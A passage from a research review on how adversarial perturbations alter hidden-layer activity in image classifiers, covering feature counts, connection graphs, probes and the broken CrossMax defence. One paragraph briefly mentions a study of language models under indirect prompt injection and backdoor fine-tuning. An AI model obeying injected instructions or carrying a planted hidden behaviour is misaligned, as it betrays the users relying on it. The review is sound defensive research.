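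Even those 3 points may come largely from better classification in general rather than from removing adversarial noise. In the adversarially trained network, the blocks also raised accuracy on clean images by 3 points. Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy is a rough measure of how many correct answers survive. With the blocks, this share rises only from 84% to 85% under the 10-step attack and from 63% to 65% under the 2,000-step attack.

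Xie and colleagues did check that the gain wasn't just due to extra parameters. They replaced the averaging with nothing and kept the 1×1 convolution, and this "null" block did worse than every denoising version when the attacker knew the network. Against the five competition attacks, whose authors hadn't targeted these networks, the evidence was more mixed:

| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Accuracy under all five attacks |
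|---|---|
| No blocks | 43.1% |
| Null blocks | 44.1% |
| Blocks that average over nearby positions | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| Blocks that average over the whole map | 46.2% to 46.4% |

In this test, removing local noise did no better than the null block. Averaging over the whole map did help, but it can do this in two ways. It can suppress spurious activity, and it can partly restore a feature that an attack has weakened at one position by using similar positions elsewhere. Its benefit is therefore also compatible with the disruption account.

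Filtering also depended on the rest of the block. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under the 10-step attack was 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. Without the connection that adds back the original activations, training failed. Xie and colleagues concluded that a filter removes useful signal along with noise, and that the network has to learn to balance removing noise against keeping signal. The blocks modestly improve a defence, but they are weak evidence that added activity causes the wrong label.

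### How many features an attack switches on

Feature maps show where a layer is active. To estimate how many features are active, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of a ResNet18 and counted active features for 100,000 images per condition. The figures in brackets are ratios to the clean count.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.28) | 40.4 (1.12) |
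| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.29) | 42.1 (1.28) |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.10) | 75.9 (1.23) |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03) | 101.5 (1.39) |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02) | 351.4 (2.79) |

"Layer 1" to "layer 4" are the network's four main stages, each containing several layers. Gorton and Lewis describe the FGSM increase as staying near 1.3 through layer 3, but in their table it is 1.10 in layer 2 and 1.03 in layer 3. The ratios here come from the table. In September 2025, they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

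FGSM has a larger effect than PGD at the first convolution, but its effect then fades, and PGD's ends up far larger. This fits how the two methods work. FGSM takes a single full-budget step, which creates a large disturbance at the input, while PGD corrects its perturbation repeatedly, which can keep it effective through more layers. But Gorton and Lewis don't give either attack's budget, and a difference in budget could explain some of the contrast.

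They interpret the jump at layer 4 as a sign that PGD exploits interference between overlapping features, and that this interference accumulates with depth. Their experiments on small models address that idea more directly. A simpler possible explanation for the count is that the autoencoder is responding to activations unlike those it was trained on.

Such an autoencoder typically decides whether feature j is active by computing

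ReLU(uⱼ · h + bⱼ)

where uⱼ is a learned direction and bⱼ an offset, usually negative, that keeps the feature silent on most inputs. Training sets these offsets to suit familiar activations. If an attack adds a large change Δ, each feature's sum moves by uⱼ · Δ, up for some features and down for others. Most features were silent beforehand, so the upward moves can activate new ones while many of the downward moves have no visible effect. A long enough change in almost any direction could raise the count in this way, even if the network itself represented nothing that matched those features.

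*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) gives a reason to take this seriously. Siddiqui and Breuel collected activations from a ResNet-50 on clean and attacked images and projected them onto two dimensions. The two groups already differed after the first stage, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped, even at positions that probably showed only background. Such projections can exaggerate gaps between groups, but three projection methods gave consistent results. If ResNet18 behaves similarly, the autoencoder's input is least like its training data in the same layer where the count jumps.

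It would help to separate the explanations if we measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on attacked images, and if we repeated the count after adding a random vector to the clean layer-4 activations, with the same length as PGD's activation change. If that count also rose to around 350, the jump would mostly reflect the size of the change. Gorton and Lewis report neither check, and no count for images with random noise. Their result is good evidence that PGD makes layer 4 very different from its clean state, but not that it activates 225 more of the network's own features.

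The FGSM column raises another problem for the overpowering account. FGSM barely increased the number of active features at layer 4. If it still changed many of the labels, then a wrong answer doesn't require a large increase in active features, even though strong attacks produce one. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often each attack succeeded, so we don't know how many labels FGSM changed.

### Where the growth starts

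To find out which layers make a network vulnerable, Siddiqui and Breuel divided each network into six modules and trained it on clean images. Then they reset some of the modules and retrained those on attacked images while keeping the others fixed. They also did the reverse, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining parts of it on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules on attacked images made the network much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness. When Siddiqui and Breuel tested a ResNet-18 layer by layer, the first layer brought the largest single gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

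The pattern was less clear on the larger images of ImageNet, where the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also had a strong effect. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because most of the network's parameters lie in its higher modules. They still conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, a stronger claim than their ImageNet results support.

Bakiskan and colleagues ran a similar study on CIFAR-10 a year later and published the numbers. They trained a small ResNet on attacked images, froze its early layers, and retrained the rest from scratch on clean images. The loss in the table is the average under a 100-step PGD attack.

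| Layers trained on attacked images | Loss under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1 |
| First convolution and stage 1 | 19.8 |
| Up to stage 2 | 10.7 |
| Up to stage 3 | 6.8 |
| All except the final linear layer | 2.3 |
| All | 1.6 |

The first few layers cut the loss by nearly half, which agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's results. But this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a loss of 19.8 still means a probability of about 3 in a billion. As Bakiskan and colleagues point out, adversarial training of the first quarter of the network brought no visible gain in accuracy, though it made the network less confident in its wrong answers. They got clearer evidence by retraining a single layer of a robust network on clean images, which lowered accuracy under attack much more when that layer was early.

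They also trained the early layers on clean images, froze them, and retrained the rest on attacked images. With the first convolution and stage 1 frozen, the loss under attack was 1.78, close to the 1.74 they got when they trained every layer on attacked images. With stage 2 frozen as well, it rose to 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.30 that random guessing among ten classes gives. When they froze a little more, the network failed to learn at all. They attribute this to the perturbation, which by then has grown too large for later layers to handle. In this network, later layers could apparently make up for a vulnerable stage 1, but not when stage 2 was vulnerable too.

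Retraining shows where a defence works best, which may not be where the perturbation grows most. Changing an early layer alters the input of every later one, so it could help even if the later layers did most of the amplifying. But direct measurements also support the idea that the growth starts early. When Bakiskan and colleagues compared the relative size of the perturbation in ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the gap widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. This is compatible with the late jump in Gorton and Lewis's feature count, because a perturbation can grow for many layers before it pushes many features over their thresholds.

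Adversarial training largely removes the difference between clean and attacked activations, but some attacks still succeed. In Siddiqui and Breuel's projections of adversarially trained networks, the two groups overlapped closely and were densest in the same regions. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that the successful attacks turn one normal activation pattern into another instead of producing unfamiliar ones. If they are right, a large amount of spurious activity could explain many attacks on ordinary networks, but adversarially trained networks must also fail in some other way.

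## How perturbations alter the activity pattern of the clean image

A perturbation can also change the predicted label by altering activity that the clean image already produces. For example, it might suppress a feature map that detects a panda's ears without adding any new activity. Researchers have looked for these changes in the connections between units and in individual feature maps.

### Graphs of the strongest connections

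Gebhart and colleagues drew graphs with a node for every pixel, hidden unit and class score. They weighted each connection by |w · hᵤ|, the absolute value of its trained weight times the sending unit's activation. A convolution becomes many connections, one for each number that a filter reads at each position.

They analysed these graphs with persistent homology, a method from topology that records how long a structure, here a group of connected units, lasts as a threshold changes. The method starts with no connections and adds them one at a time, from strongest to weakest. A new group appears when a connection links two units that had no connections before. When a later connection joins two groups, the younger one ends. Its lifetime is the weight at which it appeared minus the weight at which it ended, so a long-lived group has an internal connection much stronger than its links to older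 groups.

Using absolute values and this order goes back to Gebhart and Schrater's *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017). They reasoned that a large negative connection affects the next layer as much as a large positive one, and that the strongest connections best describe the overall flow of information. They aimed to detect attacks, and they report 98% accuracy in telling adversarial digits from clean ones.

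Detecting a change is easier than identifying what kind it is. In a hypothetical network, units A and B feed units C and D. On the clean image, the connection from A to C has weight 9, the one from B to D has weight 6, and the one from A to D has weight 2. If we add connections from strongest to weakest, the first two form separate groups, and the third joins them.

| | A–C | B–D | A–D | B–C | Lifetime of the B–D group |
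|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Attack doubles the activation of A | 18 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Attack cuts the activation of B by a third | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The first attack only adds activity and the second only removes it, but both halve the lifetime of the B–D group. Lifetimes alone therefore can't distinguish the overpowering account from the disruption account. The full record differs between the two attacks because it also lists the weights at which each group appears and ends.

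### Recovering the true class from the graph

Gebhart and colleagues trained small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). One version used ReLU and the other used the sigmoid function, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. They also trained a variant of AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with PGD and the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

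To compare two images, they gave each connection in a group a value equal to its weight times the group's lifetime. Using only clean images, they then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict an image's class from these values. They tested it on 2,000 adversarial images per network, all of which the network had misclassified.

| Dataset and activation function | Network on clean images | Graph classifier on clean images | Graph classifier on adversarial images |
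|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

The graph classifier's accuracy fell by between 6 and 19 percentage points on adversarial images, so most of the structure it relied on was still there. Gebhart and colleagues similarly conclude that information about the true class survives across the network as a whole, while local changes cause the error. These findings are hard to use as evidence for disruption, because the overpowering account also predicts that the clean signal survives. An attack that broke up the clean pattern should have pushed accuracy much closer to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

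The recovery figures may also overstate how much information about the class survives in the later layers. The graph includes the pixels and the first layer's response to them, and an adversarial 7 still looks like a 7 in its pixels. The classifier could therefore recover the class from the early part of the graph even if the attack had erased it from later layers. Probe studies avoid this problem by using a separate classifier for each layer.

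A second concern is that Gebhart and colleagues trained the recovery classifier on their whole set of clean images, which seems to include the originals of the adversarial images. If so, the training data contained an almost identical graph with the right label for each adversarial image. High recovery would then show that an adversarial image's graph stays close to the original's graph, but not necessarily that it keeps the features shared by, for example, the graphs of all images of a 7.

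The strength of the PGD attack is also unclear. Gebhart and colleagues use a budget of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, ten times the budget. The projection would cut each step back to the limit, so PGD would lose the small steps that normally distinguish it from FGSM. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, which seems far too little to fool a digit classifier reliably. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the pixels use another scale. We can't set the PGD results aside because the recovery table combines both attacks into one figure per network.

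### Do attacks add the target class's structure?

If an attack worked by building up the wrong class, the connections it added to the graph should resemble the graphs of clean images from that class. To test this, Gebhart and colleagues took the connections that appeared in each adversarial image's groups but not in those of its clean original. They compared these added connections with the graphs of all the other clean images and arranged the similarities in a grid, sorted by class. The grid would have shown visible blocks if the added connections belonged to the target class.

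They saw no such pattern and concluded that the added connections do not belong to any particular class. This was their main reason for saying that attacks work through the structure the original image activates. But 80% of the adversarial images on AlexNet, and 89% and 100% on the smaller networks, had groups with more connections than those of the clean image. The experiment is therefore evidence only against added activity that imitates the target class, not against the scattered activity Xie and colleagues described.

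Even the narrower conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the comparison counts only connections that are new to the groups. If the clean image already uses some connections that support the target class and the attack strengthens them, the comparison doesn't count them as added. This could easily happen, because Gebhart and colleagues also found that different classes share part of their structure.

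The connections closest to the decision also make up a tiny part of the graph. In the small networks, the two fully connected layers have 1,452 × 256 and 256 × 10 connections, so less than 1% of these are in the final layer. An attack could add evidence for the target class there and barely affect a comparison of whole graphs. The evidence for missing blocks also consists of pictures, with no statistical test.

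For comparison, Gebhart and colleagues added random noise of the same length as each perturbation. They concluded from the resulting graphs that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. This control shows that adversarial changes differ from random ones, but it doesn't show which mechanism causes the difference.

### What absolute values and lifetimes hide

With ReLU or sigmoid units, activations are never negative, so a heavier connection means that the sending unit has become more active. But the absolute value hides whether the connection raises or lowers the receiving unit's input. Suppose two connections contribute +3 and −3 to a unit. If an attack doubles either one, the graph shows a weight rising from 3 to 6. Doubling the positive contribution adds 3 to the receiving unit's sum, while doubling the negative one subtracts 3, which may silence the unit.

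Multiplying weights by lifetimes creates a different problem, because it favours strong connections. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a perturbation works by adding up many small, aligned effects. For example, 1,000 connections that each contribute 0.01 to the wrong class contribute 10 in total, enough to outweigh a single connection of 5 for the right class. But a group's lifetime can't exceed the weight at which it appeared, so if each of the 1,000 connections starts its own group, each has a value of at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together their values add up to at most 0.1, while the single strong connection, in a group with a lifetime of 4, has a value of 5 × 4 = 20. A measure like this could show an almost unchanged graph even when many weak connections together determine the label.

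### Connections that training barely strengthened

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, looked at exactly the connections that this measure tends to miss. Trained networks often keep their accuracy after someone removes most of their weights. Goibert and colleagues inferred that clean images rely on a small set of "highway" connections, and proposed that adversarial images spread through the others, which they call under-optimised. They pick these out by how much training increased the size of each weight:

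|w after training| − |w before training|

The connections with the smallest values count as under-optimised. Many, but not all, will be weak. For example, a weight that shrank from 0.30 to 0.25 scores −0.05, so it enters the set before one that grew from 0.01 to 0.02, which scores 0.01.

They kept the same set of connections for all images, whereas Gebhart and colleagues reconstructed a different set for each image. They retained 2.5% of the connections in a small MNIST network and 30% of those in selected late layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then computed persistent homology on these connections. On MNIST, the number of groups alone often separated clean images from those attacked using PGD with a budget of 0.1.

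For larger networks, they trained a detector on the full persistence records of clean images. They tested it against PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the Boundary attack, which sees only the network's decisions. AUC, a common score for such detectors, is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On photographs of house numbers, under PGD with a budget of 0.01, their detector reached an AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.776 and 0.712 for two established detectors. It outperformed both on four datasets, except for a tie on CIFAR-10.

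Results were weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Goibert and colleagues did not have the network's initial weights, so they selected the smallest final weights instead. The detector still did better than its rival under PGD, but neither method did much better than guessing on the other two attacks. It's hard to know whether the idea itself failed there or the smallest final weights were a poor substitute for under-optimised connections.

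Detection doesn't show that these connections cause the error, but Goibert and colleagues offer further evidence. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, under-optimised connections gave better detection than the ones training had strengthened most. On an MNIST network, pruning a moderate number of under-optimised connections seemed to improve accuracy under PGD. They report both results only as plots, and they describe the second cautiously because earlier research on pruning and robustness had reached no clear conclusion.

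They also give a mathematical reason why pruning might help. In a ReLU network, the effect of pixel j on the score of class k, for a small change, is

∂gₖ / ∂xⱼ = Σ W(α)

The sum runs over all paths α of active units that lead from the pixel to the class score, and W(α) is the product of the weights along the path. Each active path adds a term, so Goibert and colleagues suggest that having many nearly useless paths makes a network sensitive. But terms with opposite signs can cancel. If a pixel has only two paths, which contribute +3 and −3, it has no effect on the score, and removing either path leaves an effect of size 3. Pruning therefore reduces sensitivity only if it doesn't remove too many paths that cancel others.

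This hypothesis is closer to the overpowering account than to the disruption account, because it describes extra activity that spreads along routes the clean image hardly uses. It seems to contradict Gebhart and colleagues, who describe changes along the image's dominant routes. But both may be describing real parts of the same change, because Gebhart and colleagues give most weight to strong connections, while Goibert and colleagues discard the connections that training strengthened most. Goibert and colleagues don't report how random noise affects the connections they keep. They illustrate the claim that noise leaves persistence records stable with points arranged in a circle rather than with images in a network.

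*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) later applied persistent homology to the activations of six language models and found that adversarial conditions made their structure simpler, with fewer and larger features. The conditions were indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and fine-tuning that plants a hidden behaviour. Neither is a small perturbation, because an injected instruction changes the meaning of the input and fine-tuning changes the model itself. The findings therefore do little to explain why a classifier mislabels an image with nearly invisible noise.

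### Suppressed and promoted concepts

Connection graphs rarely show what a changed unit detects. To find out, Xu and colleagues applied network dissection to four layers of a ResNet-152. This technique compares the places where a feature map is most active with areas of the image that people have labelled as, say, "lamp" or "orange". If the two overlap enough, the feature map counts as a detector of that concept.

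In one attack the network classified a table lamp as a studio couch, and in another it classified an airliner as a seashore. In the deepest layer that Xu and colleagues examined, detectors for lamps and airplanes responded less to the attacked images, while detectors for sofas and beaches responded more. For the lamp, the change was already visible in an early layer, where a detector for orange responded less. In the airliner attack, a detector for blue hardly changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because both sky and sea are blue.

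So the same attack suppressed evidence for the true class and promoted evidence for the wrong one. These are two selected examples, but a broader test gave some support. Under untargeted PGD, the feature maps that changed most were more likely than randomly chosen maps to match a labelled concept, especially in deep layers, so attacks evidently affect the parts of the network that represent recognisable things. However, this test measures how far the active area moves or changes, not whether activity rises or falls.

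A different experiment suggests that promotion is necessary for at least some targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues located the part of a flatworm picture that most supported the label "flatworm" and let the attack change only those pixels. The attack then needed a much larger perturbation to make the network answer "knot", and the highest value on their map of local distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They attribute this to the original attack having promoted evidence for "knot" in another part of the image, which the restricted attack could not change.

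The location of the changes seems to matter more than their number, which partly answers the objection that any attack gets harder with fewer pixels to change. Attacks remained effective when restricted to the most influential parts of the perturbation, wherever these lay. Under this restriction, Carlini and Wagner's attack on a ResNet changed about 21,000 pixel values instead of about 268,000 and still succeeded every time. The perturbation's average L2 length rose only from 0.697 to 0.727.

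Xu and colleagues also masked ten feature maps in the last convolutional layer, which means they set them to zero. These maps were both sensitive to attacks and interpretable.

| ResNet-152 | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random maps masked | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive, interpretable maps masked | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

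Random masking didn't help, so these ten maps in particular mattered to the attack. But a masked map outputs zero for both the clean image and the attacked one, so masking removes any activity the attack added there and also makes any loss of activity there irrelevant. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the added activity or the lost activity did the damage.

### The panda's ear and the monkey's eye

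The most detailed case comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They built a visual tool for tracing an error back through a ResNet-101. For each image, it looks for a small set of feature maps F that is enough to reproduce the network's prediction, by minimising

(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|

Here p(x) is the normal prediction, p(x; F) is the prediction with only the maps in F, and λ sets the penalty for using more maps. The tool compares these sets for a clean image, its attacked version and a normal image of the wrong class. An expert can then pick a map that behaves differently and ask which earlier maps contributed to the difference.

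The expert, a member of the team that had won the 2017 attack competition, examined a picture of a panda that the network classified as a guenon monkey after an attack. A feature map that responds to black, round patterns was active at the panda's ear in the clean image but not in the attacked one. He traced the missing activity to an earlier map that detects boundaries between black and white and had missed the outline of the ear. The same early map contributed most to other missing patterns in later layers.

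He then looked for where the monkey came from. A map that responds to the eyes of various animals had become active in the top right corner of the attacked picture, where there was no eye. Next to it, a dark strip between two lighter patches looked a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. The strip was also in the clean picture, but the network had not responded to it there as part of a face. In the attacked picture, the strip and the false eye together activated a map for monkey faces.

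The same process occurred with a picture of a cannon. The network stopped detecting the shafts of the wheel and then the wheel itself. Meanwhile, streaks on the ground and the gun mount produced stronger responses in maps for the net and the throat of a racket, and the network classified the picture as "racket".

In both cases the network lost a feature of the true class and gained one of the wrong class, so both accounts apply. For the panda, the loss and the gain happened in roughly the same place. The gains also built on things that were in the picture, which fits Gebhart and colleagues' view that attacks exploit what the image already activates. We don't know whether the missing ear or the false eye would have changed the label on its own. The tool estimates contributions, but the expert did not restore the ear on the attacked image and check the answer.

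It's also unclear how typical these cases are. One expert chose both images and interpreted the feature maps by eye. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues counted how often an attacked image moved steadily away from its original and towards the wrong class through the last eight layers. On pictures from 100 classes, they found this pattern in only about 4% of comparisons with the most similar image of the wrong class. Their criterion is strict, since a single layer that breaks the trend rules out the pattern. They may also have missed some cases because the sets of maps are hard to extract. Even so, they could not show a steady path like the one from panda to monkey for most attacks.

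### An attack that disrupts features on purpose

Ganeshan and colleagues asked what would happen if an attack aimed at the hidden layers instead of the class scores. Their Feature Disruptive Attack, FDA, first records which activations are above average at each position on the clean image. It assumes that these support the current prediction, which they admit is only an approximation. It then tries to increase the following quantity at every layer:

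L = log ‖activations that were below average‖ − log ‖activations that were above average‖

The attack therefore weakens the clean pattern and strengthens everything else. Despite its name, it combines disruption with added activity.

They compared the attacked image's activations just before the class scores with the clean image's. Every attack had the same budget of 8 brightness levels and 10 steps. The table shows the cosine between the two sets of activations, converted from the distances they report. A value of 1 means the direction did not change.

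| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, closing the gap between the top two classes | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| PGD, lowering the predicted class | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PGD, raising the least likely class | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| FDA | 0.19 | 0.45 |

On ResNet-152, FDA moved the activations much further from the clean pattern than any version of PGD, but on Inception-V3 the difference was small. These numbers, like the cosines that Mikriukov and colleagues reported, don't show how much of the clean pattern is left.

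Ganeshan and colleagues also used feature inversion to see what survived each attack. In this method, a computer adjusts an image until it produces a given set of activations, which gives a rough picture of what they contain. After PGD, the reconstructions from deep layers looked very similar to those for the clean image, but after FDA the original object was no longer recognisable. This evidence comes from only a few pictures, but it doesn't depend on the network's class scores.

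They also gave the attacked images to a captioning program built from Inception-V3. The CIDEr score, which measures how well a caption agrees with ones written by people, was 103.2 for clean images, 48.0 under PGD and 4.9 under FDA, close to the 2.8 for pure noise. PGD left the program with a good deal of usable information, but the score still fell by more than half. Some of that drop could come from added content, since a caption also scores lower if it mentions an object that isn't there.

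FDA can largely erase the clean pattern with a small perturbation. Ordinary attacks may not work this way, because they have a different objective. With a budget of 4 levels on ResNet-152, FDA changed 97.7% of the labels, while PGD that lowers the predicted class's score changed 99.5%. If the reconstructions are a fair guide, PGD did not need to erase the image's features to change the labels.

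## Whether the original class can still be read from hidden layers

Reconstructed images can show what remains after an attack, but only for a few images at a time. A linear probe's accuracy can be measured over many images at each layer. If a probe can still classify an attacked panda image as "panda" from a layer's activations, some information that distinguishes pandas from other animals has survived up to that layer.

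### What a probe responds to

A linear probe computes class scores from one layer's activations h:

s = Wh + b

Here s has one score per class, and the probe's answer is the class with the highest score. Researchers train W and b on clean images, then apply the probe to attacked images without retraining it. Doing this at every layer gives one curve for clean images and one for attacked images.

A probe has a margin of its own. If w_y and w_k are the rows of W for the true class and a rival, an activation change Δ moves the margin between them by

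(w_y − w_k) · Δ

So for any pair of classes, the change in the probe's margin depends only on the part of Δ along a single direction. In a layer with d units, a change in a random direction typically has 1/√d of its length along any one direction. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the third stage of a ResNet-152 outputs 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14, or 200,704 numbers, so the typical share is 1/448. An attack could therefore change this layer a lot but barely change the probe's margin, unless the change lined up with the probe's direction for that pair.

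A probe's accuracy can drop whether the noise disrupts the image's signal or overpowers it, because the probe also fails if added activity raises a rival class's score. The probe's score for the true class, s_y, helps distinguish the two. It should drop starting at the layer where the clean pattern breaks up if the noise disrupts the signal, and stay about the same if the noise overpowers it.

### Middle layers when the attack targets the output

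The best-known result comes from a 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*. It reports that in ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the intermediate activations for attacked images still largely match the original class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, describe an experiment with the same dataset and type of network, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

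Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe on every layer and tested the probes on 128 attacked images with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Accuracy on clean images rose from layer to layer, and accuracy on attacked images was only slightly lower until the very last layers. The probes assigned more probability to the attacker's target class only in those last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that if an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the intermediate features are still mostly those of a dog.

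The accuracies appear only as curves. With 128 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between layers could be due to chance. The plots show probabilities instead of scores, so we can't tell whether evidence for the true class fell in the last layers or evidence for the target class rose.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested smaller networks in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* At every residual block, they averaged the activations of each class's training images to get a "class centre", then assigned each test image to the class whose centre was closest in direction. They attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a version of PGD that adapts its step size, again with a budget of 8 levels. They then chose each image's class by a vote among three of the middle blocks.

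| Accuracy on attacked images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| Blocks 2 and 4 | 36.3% | 38.5% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 43.0% | 45.1% |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 | 44.2% | 46.1% |

These figures are far above both the network's own 4.9% and the 10% expected from guessing, so the middle blocks clearly keep information about the original class. But more than half of the images still got a wrong label, so "largely faithful" overstates the result. Part of the shortfall may come from the method. A class centre is cruder than a trained probe, and Sun and colleagues used a detector to decide which images went to the vote. On ResNet-20, the detector missed about a fifth of the attacked images, and the network probably mislabelled most of those. However, they also picked the blocks that did best on attacked images, which inflates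 the ResNet-20 result. This is less of a problem for ResNet-18, where they reused the same blocks.

Findings also differ somewhat on where the original class is lost. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images by their nearest neighbours among the activations and found that accuracy dropped with depth in the network. Sun and colleagues also describe a gradual move from the right class to the wrong one. Network depth may explain some of the difference, since the last two residual blocks are a quarter of the eight in ResNet-18 but only 4% of the 50 in ResNet-152.

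### Attacks on a single layer

An attacker can target a probe instead of the network's output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this with 512 images for probes at several depths, including layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Probe accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but recovered at layers further away. Attacks on early layers mostly affected early layers, and likewise for middle and late layers. They call this "adversarial layer de-correlation".

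I think the most useful result of this experiment is that a small perturbation can make any of these probes fail completely. So the probes that kept working under an ordinary attack did so only because the attack wasn't aimed at them.

The experiment also shows that a failed probe doesn't mean that the class information is gone. Later layers compute everything from the activations of earlier ones. If an attack reduces the probe at layer 27 to 0% and the late layers still give the right answer, the information must have passed through layer 27 in some form that the probe missed. (The exception would be a probe placed inside a residual block, because the block's skip connection could carry the information around it.)

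The same reasoning applies to an ordinary attack on the output. The probe in the middle gives the right class, but the activations there must already contain whatever makes the later layers go wrong, because those layers have no other input. "Only fool the final layer" is therefore a fair description of the probes' answers, but the perturbation also acts on earlier layers. Siddiqui and Breuel found that clean and attacked activations differed substantially at every level.

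The separation between layers may also not be general. *LAFEAT*, a 2021 paper, reports that an attack on the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained WideResNet scrambled features throughout the model and led to wrong final outputs. Its illustration compares the strongest channels for clean and attacked airplane images, but channels can change a lot without changing a probe's answer. The wrong outputs are harder to reconcile with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that attacks on middle layers leave the late ones intact. The two experiments used different networks and possibly different attack objectives, and it's not clear which difference matters.

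### Combining the layers as a defence

If an attack on the output leaves the middle layers mostly correct, a network could let those layers vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built such a defence, in which every chosen layer has its own linear classifier. Simply averaging the scores would be risky, because one badly fooled layer can outweigh the others. Suppose an attack has fooled only layer C in this invented example:

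| | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 2 |
| Layer B | 5 | 2 |
| Layer C | 3 | 20 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |

The average gives "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−17, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, which is 0 for both classes here, so nothing changes. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class instead of the average. The median is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is "cat". For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median.

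On a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, CrossMax kept some accuracy with a budget of 5 levels, while the last layer alone and a plain average lost all accuracy at about 3 levels. A stronger defence used a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on stacks of four copies of each image, with added noise and different resolutions. It was tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and a budget of 8 levels.

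| Accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| The same, with its layers combined | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

Combining the layers seemed to add 12 points on one dataset and 21 on the other. If these numbers were right, they would be good evidence that a small perturbation can't easily mislead many layers at once.

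Those results did not hold up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the single-network version with the official code and designed attacks against it, keeping the attack budget at 8 levels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
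| Also computing the attack on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence had gradient masking, meaning that its gradients didn't point towards nearby adversarial examples even though these existed. Both CrossMax and the random noise contributed to this. The attackers got around CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average, finding perturbations for that easier network and using them on the real one. They also checked the original evaluation by altering the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

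Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The figures above come from the corrected version, which uses 100 test images.

So an attacker who targets the combination can mislead enough layers within the same budget. This does not prove that every layer can be wrong at once, because CrossMax fails once enough of them are wrong. The defended network also differs from the one in the probe experiment. Still, I would not read the original probe curves as evidence that middle layers are robust, because they show what happens to those layers when an attack does not target their answers.

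### Distances to the correct class and simpler concepts

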